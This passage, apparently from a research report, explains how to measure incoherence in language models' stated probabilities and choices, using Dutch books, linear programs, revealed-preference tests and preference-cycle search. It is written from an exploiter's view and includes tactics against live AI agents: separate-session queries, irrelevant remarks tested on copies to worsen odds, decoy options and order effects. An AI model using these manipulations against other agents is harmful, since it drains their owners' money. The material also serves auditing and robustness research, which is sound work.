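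### De Finetti's theorem

The calculation uses a theorem from de Finetti's *La prévision* (1937). For a finite list of events, no Dutch book exists against an agent's betting quotients exactly when a single probability distribution over the possible outcomes produces all of them.

*The birth of (a robust) Arbitrage Theory in de Finetti's early contributions* (Maggis, 2023) gives a modern version of the proof, half of which takes only a few lines. If such a distribution exists, every ticket costs its expected payout under that distribution, so any combination of tickets has an expected profit of zero. A combination that made money in every outcome would have a positive expected profit, so no such combination can exist.

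The other half of the proof must supply a book whenever the quotients break a rule of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how to build one for two events that can't both happen. If the agent's price for "one or the other" is lower than the sum of its two separate prices, the bookie sells it the separate tickets and buys the combined one. If the combined price is higher, the bookie does the reverse. This is enough to prove the theorem, but an exploiter with fourteen prices may find several broken rules and wants the best book available.

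### The linear program

Andrews and Sarkar find the best book with a linear program, a standard method for maximising a quantity under linear constraints. They first list the atoms, which are the finest outcomes that the events distinguish. Their events concern a stock's next daily return, measured in standard deviations of its recent returns, and the four atoms are below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, and 1 or above. Each event is a combination of atoms. For example, "the return is between −1 and 1" covers the middle two.

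The exploiter then chooses a stake bᵢ for each event, positive to buy the ticket and negative to sell it. If the agent's price for event i is pᵢ, the exploiter's profit in a given atom is

b₁(m₁ − p₁) + … + bₙ(mₙ − pₙ),

where mᵢ is 1 if event i happens in that atom and 0 if it doesn't. The program looks for the stakes that make the smallest of these profits as large as possible. To do so, it adds a variable t, requires the profit in every atom to be at least t, and maximises t.

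The absolute values of the stakes may sum to at most 1. Without this cap, doubling every stake would double the profit, so any incoherence would allow an unlimited guaranteed profit. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) leaves the stakes uncapped, so it records only whether a Dutch book exists. With the cap, the result is the arbitrage profit, the largest profit an exploiter can guarantee per unit staked.

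One of Andrews and Sarkar's cases shows how this works. A model gave these three probabilities, among others:

- 0.4000 for a return from −1 to 0
- 0.3833 for a return from 0 to 1
- 0.8167 for a return from −1 to 1

The first two ranges make up the third, so their probabilities should add up to 0.8167, but the total is only 0.7833. The best book is to buy a third of a unit of each part, for 0.2611 in total, and sell a third of a unit of the whole for 0.2722.

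| Next return | Bought tickets pay | Exploiter pays on the sold ticket | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| From −1 to 0 | 0.3333 | 0.3333 | 0.0111 |
| From 0 to 1 | 0.3333 | 0.3333 | 0.0111 |
| Anything else | 0 | 0 | 0.0111 |

The program bet on only three of the 14 events the model had priced in this case. Andrews and Sarkar chose the case because it was particularly incoherent.

The profit is guaranteed only if the list of atoms covers every possible outcome. Suppose an agent prices a Democratic win at 0.45 and a Republican win at 0.45. An exploiter who lists only those two outcomes will buy both tickets for 0.90 and expect to make 0.10. If a third candidate wins, the exploiter loses the 0.90. Kato (2026) notes more generally in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* that entering an incorrect logical relation spoils the result, while leaving a relation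 out can only reduce the measured incoherence. An exploiter who isn't sure whether an outcome is possible should therefore include it.

Long lists of events can also make the program too big to run. The computation it requires grows only moderately with the number of atoms and events, as Andrews notes, but each additional yes-or-no event can double the number of atoms. Ten unrelated events produce 1,024 atoms, and thirty produce more than a billion.

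### Why the profit equals a distance

The arbitrage profit also measures how far the agent's prices are from coherence. Take any coherent set of prices, and let d be the largest difference between one of them and the agent's price for the same event. If the coherent prices were the true probabilities, no ticket would be mispriced by more than d, so the exploiter would expect to make at most d per unit staked. A guaranteed profit can't be larger than an expected one, so no book can guarantee more than d per unit staked. This holds for every coherent set, and the nearest one gives the tightest limit.

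The minimax theorem shows that the best book reaches this limit exactly. Andrews and Sarkar prove it in an appendix. Dragonevskiy (2026) gives a proof of a few lines in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* and credits the result to earlier work.

In the stock example, raising each of the two parts by 0.0111 and lowering the whole by 0.0111 gives 0.4111, 0.3944 and 0.8056, which add up correctly apart from rounding. No smaller adjustment would work, since three changes have to close a gap of 0.0334. This is also why books with many tickets tend to earn less. A gap of 0.0334 between the prices of two wordings of the same event would need only two tickets and would earn 0.0167 per unit staked.

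The distance is also the margin an agent would have to leave on each side of its fair prices to avoid a guaranteed loss. In the stock example, a margin of 1.12 cents on tickets that pay $1 would be enough.

Margins don't have to be equal. An agent with separate buying and selling prices is safe from a sure loss exactly when some coherent set of prices fits between them, a result Dragonevskiy credits to Walley. An exploiter who has found a copy's reservation prices can put them into the program, using the agent's highest buying price for each ticket the exploiter would sell and the agent's lowest selling price for each ticket the exploiter would buy. Maggis quotes an earlier author's remark that finance theorists of the 1970s arrived at essentially de Finetti's theorem, 40 years after him, in a form that allows for a gap between buying and selling prices.

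### One per cent of what?

A "unit staked" here is a unit of possible payout, not money at risk. With a $1 stake, the stock example has three tickets that would each pay 33.3 cents. Taken one at a time, the exploiter can lose at most 13.3 cents, 12.8 cents and 6.1 cents on them. If each bet had to be backed separately, the exploiter would put up 32.2 cents to make 1.1 cents, a return of about 3.5%. A break-even stake of $2,900 for mapping GPT-OSS-120B means tickets with a total face value of $2,900, for which the exploiter would normally need less than $2,900 in cash.

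In *Two Measures of Incoherence*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1998) divide the sure loss by the amount one side has to put up, once for each side. The agent in the example would put up 67.8 cents, so its sure loss on this book is 1.6% of that amount.

The guaranteed profit depends on how stakes are capped. Kato limits the stake on each event separately, so the profit equals a weighted total of the changes needed to make the prices coherent, rather than the largest single change. An exploiter who could stake up to $1 on each of the three tickets would make 3.3 cents.

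*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) considers bets made at different times against a model whose current predictions differ from what it should expect to predict after learning more. If the two differ by at most D in the probability of any event, the largest share of starting wealth that an exploiter can be sure of taking is D/(1 + D). For D = 0.25, that share is 20%. To interpret a claim that a model "loses 2% for certain", readers therefore need to know what the 2% is a share of, and studies that use different caps can't be compared directly.

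### Fifteen models and 100 stock-days

Andrews and Sarkar drew two stocks on each of 50 trading dates between August and December 2025, for a total of 100 stock-days. GPT-OSS-120B came out just before this period, so its training data can't include the returns. The 14 questions about each stock-day covered every event that the four ranges can form, except the impossible event and the certain one. The questions didn't name the company. With all the variations, the study used 365,100 queries.

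The 95% confidence interval for GPT-OSS-120B's average arbitrage profit ran from 0.0015 to 0.0027. The models gave their answers to four decimal places, and rounding could produce a profit of at most 0.00005, so rounding does not explain the incoherence. The arbitrage profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days but at least 0.005 on only 15. A margin of half a cent on each side would have protected an agent with these odds on about 85 of the 100 stock-days.

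The study queried each of the other 14 models once per event. They included Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the study covers recent models, though not the newest. An agent as incoherent as Mistral Small 3.2, the least coherent of the 15, would need a margin of roughly 20 cents on a $1 ticket.

Accuracy varied much less than coherence did. Andrews and Sarkar measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and what happened. Lower is better, and always answering 0.5 would score 0.25. The fifteen models scored between 0.1966 and 0.2157. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in profit and only 32 in accuracy. Ranking the models by profit and by accuracy gave similar orders, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But one model would lose about a hundred times as much to an exploiter as another, even though the models might seem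 nearly interchangeable from their Brier scores alone.

Probabilities can be coherent without being accurate. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. No Dutch book exists against this forecaster, because the prices all come from a single distribution, even though that distribution is absurd.

They also caution that nobody could trade on the predictions they collected, so the "profits" measure incoherence, not financial returns. No model had agreed to bet at its stated odds, and the odds may not reflect anything it believes. The results come from one kind of question, about stock returns, and the experiments on how to ask it used only GPT-OSS-120B. The study is strong evidence that models give incoherent probabilities, but much weaker evidence that anyone could make 0.2 or 20 cents on the dollar from a live agent.

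### Which questions bring out incoherence

Andrews and Sarkar's results suggest that an exploiter's choice of which events to ask about matters a good deal. Adding events to a set can never lower the arbitrage profit, because the exploiter can bet nothing on the new ones. But adding unrelated events doesn't help much. When Andrews and Sarkar combined one stock's 14 events with another's, the profit was the larger of the two separate profits, because an exploiter with a limited stake does best by betting all of it on the stock with the worse prices.

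Adding 16 questions about both stocks at once, such as whether A and B would both fall by more than one standard deviation, raised the profit further, by an average of 0.0024. That increase was larger than the whole profit in the basic experiment.

More questions might explain part of that, so they also compared sets of equal size. Each set had four joint events and the four ranges for one stock, A. In the linked sets, every joint event had A landing in the same range and B landing in a different one of its four ranges, so the four probabilities had to add up to the probability of A's range. The other sets spread the joint events across different ranges, so no such sum had to hold. The linked sets yielded 0.001 more profit on average, and 0.0021 more in a similar test with one stock on two days.

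*How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) illustrates the underlying difference with a weather example. If someone gives probabilities for "warm", "rainy", "warm and rainy" and "warm or rainy", the first three determine the fourth, and any other value is incoherent. Without the fourth, the first three only have to satisfy an inequality, so they can be wrong without being incoherent. An exploiter should therefore ask about events whose probabilities must add up exactly to those of other events.

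The wording of the query also affected the arbitrage profit. The table shows the effect of each change on GPT-OSS-120B's profit for the same 14 events.

| Change to the query | Arbitrage profit |
|---|---|
| State how many of the past 60 returns fell in each range | Lower |
| Tell the model to count them itself, then use its judgment | Much higher |
| Name the company | Higher |
| Name the company and add a news headline | Much higher |
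| Ask about an event and its opposite together | Lower |
| Ask about two less closely related events together | Higher |
| Ask about all 14 events together | Almost zero |
| Average five answers to each question | Slightly lower |
| Add an irrelevant remark from the customer | Higher for most remarks, by up to about ten times |

The first two rows look contradictory. Perhaps the model had to redo the count in every session and sometimes got a different result, whereas a stated count never changed. The grouped results show that asking several questions at once isn't enough to make the answers consistent. It helped when the questions were closely related, and asking all 14 together left only about as much incoherence as rounding would produce. An exploiter would want the live agent to price each ticket in a separate session.

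Averaging can't raise the profit, because errors in opposite directions cancel, but repeated answers differed too rarely for it to lower the profit much.

Andrews and Sarkar tried seven irrelevant remarks. The largest effects came from "I'm feeling really optimistic about this" and from a customer who claimed no expertise but had a gut feeling of about 70%. Those two might count as very weak evidence about the stock, but the odds also became less coherent after remarks that can't be evidence, about a phone battery at 70% and a morning coffee. Even if a remark changes the forecast, the 14 probabilities should stay consistent with each other. If the exploiter writes the request that the live agent reads, it could test such remarks on copies and include the one that works best.

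Arbitrage profit was also higher for distant events. For a single day's return two years ahead, GPT-OSS-120B gave odds with an average arbitrage profit of 0.0080, almost four times the figure for the next day. The figures for five and ten years ahead were similar. But these bets would take years to settle, and an exploiter who had to put up money for each one might earn more by leaving that money in a savings account.

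### Selected rules and complete checks

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) also measures incoherence by the profit it allows, but tests one rule at a time. It uses ten rules, each linking two to four forecasts. One rule requires the probabilities of an event and its opposite to add up to 1. Another requires two wordings of the same event to get the same probability. A third requires the probability of P times the probability of Q given P to equal the probability of both P and Q.

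Another way to limit the profit, besides capping the stakes, is to imagine that the forecaster sets the opening prices in a market where every trade moves the price. A trader who moves the price of an event from p to r gains log r − log p if the event happens and log(1 − r) − log(1 − p) if it doesn't. The more the trader corrects a price, the less profit remains.

For example, suppose a forecaster assigns an event a probability of 0.7 when it is worded one way and 0.4 when it is worded another. The trader moves both prices to 0.555. If the event happens, the trader loses 0.232 on the first and gains 0.327 on the second. If it doesn't happen, the trader gains 0.394 on the first and loses 0.299 on the second. The profit is about 0.095 either way, the most anyone could guarantee.

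The two measures can rank the same errors differently. The table compares them for an event and its opposite.

| Stated probabilities | Andrews and Sarkar's measure | Paleka and colleagues' measure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.51 | 0.005 | 0.0001 |
| 0.50 and 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.89 and 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.057 |

Paleka and colleagues' measure gives very little weight to small errors, which makes it tolerant of noise, and more weight to errors in probabilities near 0 or 1. It suits an agent that adjusts its prices as people trade with it. Andrews and Sarkar's measure is the better choice for an exploiter who trades at fixed prices up to some limit.

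Paleka and colleagues counted a check as failed if the profit was at least 0.01. On questions from prediction markets, OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed 58% of the checks on opposites, 56% on rewordings and 24% on "both P and Q". Across the models they tested, failures of the rule about conditional probability correlated strongly with poor forecasting (0.92 on the market questions and 0.71 on questions generated from news articles). The correlations for the rule about opposites were 0.60 and −0.36, so failures of that rule were an unreliable guide to accuracy.

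They also tried adjusting GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to satisfy one rule, which made the forecasts more consistent on that rule but not reliably on the others. A forecaster can pass some checks while ignoring the questions. If it answers 50% to everything, it passes the rules about opposites and rewordings but fails the conditional one, because 0.5 × 0.5 isn't 0.5.

Testing rules separately can miss a book that needs more prices than any one rule uses. Suppose an agent prices each of three candidates at 0.4, and only one can win. Any two prices add up to 0.8, so they pass a pairwise check. But an exploiter who sells a third of a unit of each collects 0.4 and pays out at most 0.333. Dragonevskiy proves more generally that limiting the number of events in a book restricts the test to small groups of prices, and that raising the limit never lowers the guaranteed profit.

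The linear program considers all the prices together. Andrews notes that if it finds no guaranteed profit, no further test of the same answers can show them to be incoherent. This matters more to an auditor than to an exploiter, who needs only one good Dutch book and can look for it with whichever rules are easiest to check. An auditor has to run the full program to rule out a Dutch book, and even then the result covers only the events and wordings in the set.

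Wordings need particular attention because Andrews and Sarkar used a single fixed format for each kind of question. The law of one price requires an agent to give the same bet the same price however it is described. An auditor can test this by entering two descriptions of a bet as separate events that happen in exactly the same atoms. Dragonevskiy ran this kind of test on small models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Their probabilities were close to coherent within one question format, but books that combined formats or used negations guaranteed a profit of up to 0.15 per unit staked. Kato reports a starker case from the documentation of Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. For the same question, Jev gave a probability of 0.22 when asked for a single number, but gave "yes" a probability of 0.01 when asked to choose between yes and no. If an agent traded at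 both prices, an exploiter could buy at 0.01, sell at 0.22 and keep the difference.

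## Testing an agent's choices for consistency

To run a money pump, an exploiter has to know which of the agent's choices conflict and how much money each conflict is worth. Economists developed tests for this decades before language models, to check whether a shopper's purchases were consistent with each other. Their approach, called revealed preference, relies on what people bought and what else they could have afforded, rather than on what they say they like.

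### What a purchase reveals

If a shopper spends 11 on one basket of goods when a second basket would have cost 8, the purchase reveals a preference for the first, because the shopper could have bought the second and spent the remaining 3 on other goods. If a shopper's purchases reveal a preference for basket A over B and for B over C, they also indirectly reveal a preference for A over C.

The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) rules out certain loops in these preferences. If a shopper's purchases show a preference for A over B, directly or through a chain of comparisons, the shopper must never buy B when A would have cost less.

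Kader (2026), in *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, gives an example with three shopping trips and three goods. Prices change between trips, and the table shows what each basket would have cost on each trip.

| | Basket 1 | Basket 2 | Basket 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip 1 | 11 (bought) | 8 | 15 |
| Trip 2 | 7 | 9 (bought) | 8 |
| Trip 3 | 12 | 13 | 15 (bought) |

On trip 1 the shopper bought basket 1, although basket 2 was cheaper by 3. On trip 2 the shopper bought basket 2, although basket 1 was cheaper by 2. These two purchases violate GARP. Baskets 2 and 3 conflict in the same way, and all three baskets form a loop, since the purchases put 1 above 2, 2 above 3, and 3 above 1.

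Afriat's theorem (1967) does for choices what de Finetti's theorem does for probabilities. A finite list of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some utility function, which gives every basket a score and always rates more goods higher, explains all of them as the best the shopper could afford. To check this, a computer looks for a score u for each basket and a positive number λ for each trip such that, for every pair of trips s and t,

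uₛ − uₜ ≤ λₜ × (cost of basket s on trip t − amount spent on trip t).

In Kader's example, trip 1 requires u₂ − u₁ to be at most −3λ₁, so basket 1 must have the higher score. Trip 2 requires u₁ − u₂ to be at most −2λ₂, so basket 2 must have the higher score, and no numbers satisfy both requirements.

### What a violation is worth

GARP is a pass-or-fail test, while the efficiency index measures how far budgets must shrink before the violations disappear. The calculation counts a basket as affordable only if it cost at most a fraction e of what the shopper spent, and lowers e from 1 until no violations remain.

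On trip 2, basket 1 would have cost 7 of the 9 that the shopper spent. Once e falls below 7/9, this trip no longer shows a preference for basket 2 over basket 1, and the loop between them breaks. The other two loops both rely on the choice of basket 2 over basket 3. Basket 3 would have cost 8/9 of the spending, so those loops break earlier, once e falls below 8/9. The index is therefore 7/9, or about 0.78.

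The money pump index converts the same conflict into a profit. The shopper paid 11 + 9 = 20 for baskets 1 and 2. Buying basket 2 on trip 1 and basket 1 on trip 2 would have cost only 8 + 7 = 15. The difference of 5, a surplus of 3 from the first trip plus 2 from the second, is 25% of spending. For any cycle, the index is the total surplus divided by the total spending. It is 3/24, or 12.5%, for the cycle between baskets 2 and 3, and 7/35, or 20%, for the cycle through all three.

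An exploiter would collect this money by charging for swaps. At trip 1's prices, the shopper would pay up to 3 to swap basket 2 for basket 1, and at trip 2's prices, up to 2 to swap back. So the exploiter has to either wait for prices to change or set them itself.

These sums are also measured in the test's currency. If a copy is spending points that expire unused, a surplus of 3 shows that it prefers basket 1 to basket 2 plus 3 points' worth of extra goods. A live agent could leave the 3 in its owner's account, and the test doesn't show that it would rather pay 3 to swap basket 2 for basket 1.

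Researchers usually summarise a whole set of purchases by the average index over all its cycles, 19.2% in this example. That average is hard to compute because, as Kader notes, 25 purchases have about 1.18 trillion possible cycles of length ten alone. Kader estimates it by random sampling. For 396 households whose shopping violated GARP, the estimates took seconds and came close to the averages over cycles of at most four purchases. An exploiter cares more about the cycle with the largest index than about the average, and an existing algorithm finds that index without listing every cycle. An auditor should ask for the largest index too, since the average can make an agent look safer than it is.

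Andrews points out that the efficiency index can equal a perfect 1 even when GARP fails. This can happen when the basket the agent turned down would have cost exactly as much as the one it bought. Suppose apples and oranges cost 1 each, and an agent with 10 to spend buys five of each. It could have bought eight apples and two oranges for the same money. Later, apples cost 2 and oranges still cost 1. The agent now has 18 to spend and buys eight apples and two oranges, although five of each would have cost only 15.

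These purchases violate GARP. But if the budgets were even slightly smaller, the agent could not have afforded the eight apples and two oranges the first time, and the conflict would disappear, so the efficiency index is 1. The money pump index is the sum of the two surpluses, 0 and 3, divided by 28, or 10.7%.

Andrews proves that the problem disappears if the tester draws prices at random from a continuous range and the agent always spends its whole budget, because exact ties then have zero probability. A tester should therefore avoid round prices. A drawback of the money pump index is that a tiny change in what the agent buys can make it jump.

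### Dividing a budget

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, ran the first of these tests on a language model, GPT-3.5-Turbo. In each test, the model made 25 decisions, each time dividing 100 points between two goods at random prices. Depending on the version, the goods were two risky assets, money now and money in a month, money for oneself and money for a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. The researchers ran each of the four versions 100 times, for a total of 10,000 decisions, and gave the same tasks to 347 people.

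GPT-3.5 was more consistent than the people, with average efficiency indices above 0.997 for all four pairs of goods. Its consistency fell significantly when the researchers stated prices as points per unit instead of units per point, although the budgets were the same. It also fell when the model had to pick one of 11 ready-made options instead of dividing the points itself.

A high score doesn't show that a model weighed the goods carefully, since an agent that always spends half its points on each good would score a perfect 1. The test is also easier to pass than it looks. Chen and colleagues note that with only two goods, it is enough to compare purchases two at a time. A test with only meat and tomatoes therefore can't detect a model whose choices conflict only in a loop of three, like those of the academic choosing between contracts. Andrews suggests using more goods and many more budgets.

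A live agent may also choose less consistently than the bare model. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Wen in which giving a model a specialist role, such as biotechnology expert, substantially reduced its compliance with GARP. Many live agents have a role like this in their system prompt.

### Cycles in noisy choices

A model may choose A over B in one session and B over A in the next, so a tester has to decide what counts as a cycle. Researchers commonly use one of two standards.

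Under the majority standard, a model that chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, must choose A over C at least half the time. A model that fails has a preference cycle in its usual choices. The mixture standard treats the model as if it drew one complete ranking at random for each choice. This is possible for three options only if

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1,

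and the same holds for every other ordering of the three.

Neither standard implies the other. A model that always chooses A over B, always chooses B over C, and chooses A over C half the time passes the majority test but fails the mixture test. If small fees don't change these choices, an exploiter could still take money from it repeatedly. The model will always swap C for B and B for A, and it will swap A for C about half the time, so the exploiter can repeat that last offer until the model accepts.

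Randomness in a model's choices can make a money pump possible even without a cycle in its preferences. A model that is equally likely to choose either of two options might pay a small fee to swap one for the other, then pay again to swap back. This works only if the fee is small enough that the model still sometimes pays it, which an exploiter can check on copies.

*Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) applied both standards to ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3. The models chose between simple gambles, such as a 7/24 chance of $5.00 and an 8/24 chance of $4.75. The gambles came in five sets of five, and the researchers presented every pair within a set in both orders, in six formats and with ten random seeds, for a total of 60,000 choices across the ten models.

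They then calculated 600 Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a consistent chooser and an unrestricted one. Only 11 gave substantial evidence of inconsistency. Ten of those concerned the mixture standard, so the researchers found only one clear cycle in 300 tests of the majority standard.

All 11 violations came from versions that Meta had trained to chat or follow instructions, the kind that a live agent is likely to run on. Seven came from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Six of the 11 occurred when the question gave chances as percentages and prizes with a dollar sign, so an exploiter who wrote chances only as fractions would have missed most of the violations.

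### What reasoning changes

The Llama models had to answer with a single token, so they couldn't reason first. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) compared how well the choices of models with and without reasoning satisfied the four axioms of expected utility theory, in which an agent values a gamble by the average utility of its outcomes.

| Axiom | How the researchers tested it |
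|---|---|
| Completeness | Ask each question with the options in both orders, and expect the same definite answer |
| Transitivity | Ask about all three pairs from a set of three options, and look for a cycle |
| Continuity | Offer $20 for certain or a p% chance of $30 (otherwise $10), raise p from 0 to 100 in steps of 5, and expect a single switch |
| Independence | Mix the same third gamble into both options, and expect the same choice |

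Models that reasoned before answering met the consistency requirements more often, across model families and sizes. Models that answered without reasoning often failed even basic ones. Prompts that told a model to act out an emotion made it slightly less consistent.

Part of the reason is probably that reasoning turns these questions into arithmetic. In the study, reasoning models given no particular goal tended to choose whichever gamble paid more on average. An agent that ranks gambles by average payout can't have a preference cycle among them unless it miscalculates. For continuity and independence, the prompts told the models to maximise their monetary gain, so those scores measure a model's arithmetic more than any preferences of its own.

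A model's reasoning doesn't always determine its answer, though. In one sample, Qwen3-8B was asked to choose between receiving $20 and $30. It reasoned at length that an AI can't receive money and concluded that it should answer "Indifferent". It then answered "B", the $30.

In another part of the study, whose result is the most useful to an exploiter, Tak and colleagues asked models for the lowest price at which they would sell an ordinary item, such as a plain white mug, and separately for the highest price they would pay for it. Every model tested had an average selling price below its average buying price, whereas people usually ask more to sell something than they would pay to get it.

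An exploiter could profit by buying the mug from such an agent and selling it back. But the averages cover several items, some of the models were small, such as Qwen3-4B, and nobody tested whether the models would go through with the trades.

### Position and irrelevant options

For open-weight models, a tester can see how strongly a model favours an option as well as which one it picks. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) did this for seven open-weight models by reading the internal scores that determine the probability of each possible answer. For five closed models, they mostly estimated the probabilities from repeated choices.

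All twelve models chose between investment portfolios, each with an expected return and a standard deviation (a measure of risk), and had to answer with a single letter. The researchers presented nearly every menu in both orders and combined the results to cancel out any bias towards the first option.

Eleven of the models scored between 0.957 and 1.000 for transitivity, where 1 means no cycles and a model choosing at random would score about 0.5. Claude 4.5 Haiku, which the paper's summary of the range leaves out, scored 0.857, meaning that one in seven of its eligible triples was a cycle. Some of those cycles may be due to chance, because the researchers estimated each of the model's preferences from about 25 answers. An estimate from so few answers can easily favor the wrong option when the model is close to indifferent.

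All twelve models also favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk whenever one was available, but they were much worse at ignoring irrelevant features of the menu.

When both options were the same portfolio, most models nearly always picked the same letter. They lost nothing by doing so, but an exploiter would be more interested in portfolios that are almost identical. There, listing an option first might be enough to get the agent to swap, and reversing the order might get it to swap back. It is unclear whether position could outweigh a small fee, because the tests in which one portfolio was clearly better used results corrected for position.

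Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both originals also changed the odds between those two. On Buchanan and Foster's scale, where 1 means no change, scores ranged from 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.122 for Gemma 4, Google's open-weight model. A score of 0.122 corresponds to a roughly fifteenfold change in the odds, enough to turn an 80% chance of choosing A into a 21% chance. If the original odds were 1,000 to 1 in A's favour, the same change would still leave A strongly favoured. An exploiter who controls the options could therefore use a decoy to change close decisions, but probably not clear ones.

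The twelve models included none that reasoned before answering, so these results may not hold for an agent that does.

### Options that are hard to compare

A model can trade return against risk by a fixed rule because both are numbers. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested choices between things with no obvious common scale. They gave five models pairs of short descriptions of wrongdoing, such as a student copying answers in an exam and a boy throwing rocks at cows, and asked which was morally worse.

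The descriptions covered seven moral principles, which make 21 pairs. The researchers used six sets of descriptions, from more to less severe, and presented each set in two orders. This gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in all.

| Standard | Sets that passed, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| One ranking that agrees with each choice at least half the time | 36 |
| One ranking that agrees with each choice at least 90% of the time | 8 |
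| A mixture of rankings | 13 |

A random pattern of 21 choices would form a ranking 0.24% of the time, so the models' choices were far from random. But 24 of the 60 sets contained at least one cycle. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent, with a single ranking in 10 of its 12 sets, six of them at the 90% level.

Reversing the order of the options in each pair changed the ranking or the set of cycles that appeared in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one of these, Grok's ranking almost completely reversed.

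When the researchers averaged each model's choices over all 12 sets, the cycles disappeared for four of the five models. All four then ranked physical harm as the worst kind of wrong and disloyalty as the least bad. For three of them, the average ranking matched no individual set's ranking. A live agent makes each choice from one description in one order, so an exploiter who relied on the averages would miss usable cycles. Averaging can also create a cycle that no individual set contains.

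Prices don't necessarily make hard comparisons consistent. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tested six models on flights, apartments and hotels. In some queries the models judged the items themselves, and in others they compared two items with listed prices. A model with one stable value for each item would answer both kinds of query consistently. The models' answers persistently disagreed, especially between the two kinds. An exploiter can take advantage of a disagreement between them only if the live agent faces both, for example if it values an apartment on its own and later compares it with another.

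These studies suggest that cycles are rare when models choose between simple gambles and more common when the options are hard to compare. The contrast is clearest between Song and colleagues, who found one clear cycle in 300 tests, and Wasson and colleagues, who found 24 failures in 60.

Some of that gap comes from how the researchers counted. Song and colleagues combined both presentation orders and required substantial evidence before recording a violation, while Wasson and colleagues kept the orders separate and counted any cycle. A set of seven options also contains 35 triples, compared with 10 in a set of five. If each triple had an independent 1.4% chance of being a cycle, about 40% of the moral sets would contain at least one, and several models in the portfolio study had cycles more often than that. Wasson and colleagues also turned reasoning off, and it is unknown whether reasoning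 would make moral choices more consistent.

An exploiter also needs tradable options. It earns nothing from a cycle among moral judgments unless the agent can pay to move from one option to the next. Apartments, flights and job contracts are better targets because they differ in several ways and have prices.

### Tests that exhaust an axiom

Most of these studies check particular properties, such as whether preferences among any three options form a cycle. A model that passes several of these checks could still fail another. Andrews argues for tests that check everything an axiom implies about the data, as the linear program does for probabilities. Afriat's theorem makes this possible for purchases, because every set of purchases that satisfies GARP has a utility function that explains it.

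Andrews also recommends giving the copy the same role throughout a batch, because there is no clear reason why a model should choose the same way when playing a cautious pensioner as when playing a day trader. For a live agent, the natural role is the one in its system prompt.

GARP doesn't test whether an agent's bets fit a single set of beliefs, which matters for a betting agent. Suppose a copy has $10 to spend on tickets that pay $1 each. Rain tickets cost 60 cents and dry tickets cost 40 cents, and the copy buys 12 rain tickets and 7 dry ones. In another session it has $100 and the prices are swapped, and it buys 70 rain tickets and 120 dry ones.

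These purchases satisfy GARP, since the copy couldn't have afforded the second set of tickets in the first session. But a risk-averse agent would buy more rain tickets than dry ones at the first prices only if it thought rain was at least 60% likely. It would buy more dry tickets than rain ones at the second prices only if it thought rain was at most 40% likely. If both sessions describe the same day and give the same forecast, no single estimate of the chance of rain explains both purchases.

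A 2015 theorem by the economists Echenique and Saito gives the complete test for this kind of conflict. A finite list of such purchases passes if and only if one set of probabilities and one utility function can explain every purchase as the choice of an agent that doesn't seek risk. A linear program can run the test. The copy never has to state a probability, so the test doesn't rely on stated odds that the agent may not act on. Andrews, writing in August 2026, found no study that had applied the test to a language model.

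## Finding a preference cycle with few queries

Song and colleagues and Wasson and colleagues could ask about every pair because their sets had only five or seven options. An agent that books apartments may choose among hundreds, and even 100 options form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. But an exploiter needs only one cycle and, unless cycles are very rare, can find one by asking about a small fraction of the pairs.

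### Choices as a tournament

In mathematics, a "tournament" is a graph with exactly one arrow between every two points. The name comes from sports. Bang-Jensen (2006), in *Hamiltonian paths in tournaments*, describes soccer teams that each play every other team once, with no ties, and represents each match by an arrow from the winner to the loser. For an agent, the points are options, and an arrow from A to B means that the agent chooses A over B, or A "beats" B. If the agent's choice varies, the arrow starts at the option it chooses more often.

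In a tournament, a preference cycle is a path along the arrows that ends where it began. Any cycle includes three options that form a cycle by themselves. To see why, take a cycle x₁ → x₂ → … → xₖ → x₁ with at least four options, and compare x₁ with an option xₘ about halfway round.

- If x₁ beats xₘ, the exploiter can drop everything between them, because x₁ → xₘ → … → xₖ → x₁ is a cycle.
- If xₘ beats x₁, the exploiter can drop everything after xₘ, because x₁ → … → xₘ → x₁ is a cycle.

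Either way, one comparison roughly halves the cycle, and the exploiter can repeat this until three options remain. A cycle of three is easier to exploit than a long one because the agent has fewer chances to refuse a trade. Since x₁ is never dropped, an exploiter who uses the option the agent already holds as x₁ will end up with a cycle that includes it.

### Sorting the options first

To find a cycle, the exploiter can arrange the options in a chain where each one beats the next. Every tournament has at least one such chain, even if it has many cycles, and merge sort will find one. Merge sort splits the options into two halves, sorts each half into a chain by the same method, and merges the two chains. To merge them, the exploiter compares the first option in each, moves the winner to the end of a new chain, and repeats until one of the old chains runs out. The exploiter then adds the rest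 of the other old chain to the end of the new one.

This works even if the agent's preferences are inconsistent, because the option that has just moved beats both options that could come next. It has just beaten the front option of the other chain, and it beats the next option in its own chain because that chain was already in order.

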